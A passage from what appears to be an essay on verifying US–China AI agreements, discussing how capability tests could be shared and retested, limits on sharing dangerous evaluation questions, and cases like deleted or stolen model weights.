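Dangerous knowledge also limits what the experts can share. They could give China 400 hacking tasks based on flaws that manufacturers have already fixed, but not 400 questions and answers about making a pathogen more dangerous. A retest on new questions would still show whether the first score was a fluke. To check the grading, China would have to rely on a few cleared reviewers, which raises the same problems as using a special advocate.

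A retest also can't settle whether the tasks measure the ability the agreement was supposed to limit. If the first 100 tasks rewarded familiarity with old software, 400 more written to the same description probably would too. China could at least use the new tasks to make that argument.

Some accusations about AI are closer to the missile case. If the US says a Chinese company trained a forbidden model last year and then deleted it, there is nothing left to test. If American spies stole the weights of a secret Chinese model, the US could test its copy as often as it liked, but it couldn't offer it to a third country without revealing the theft.
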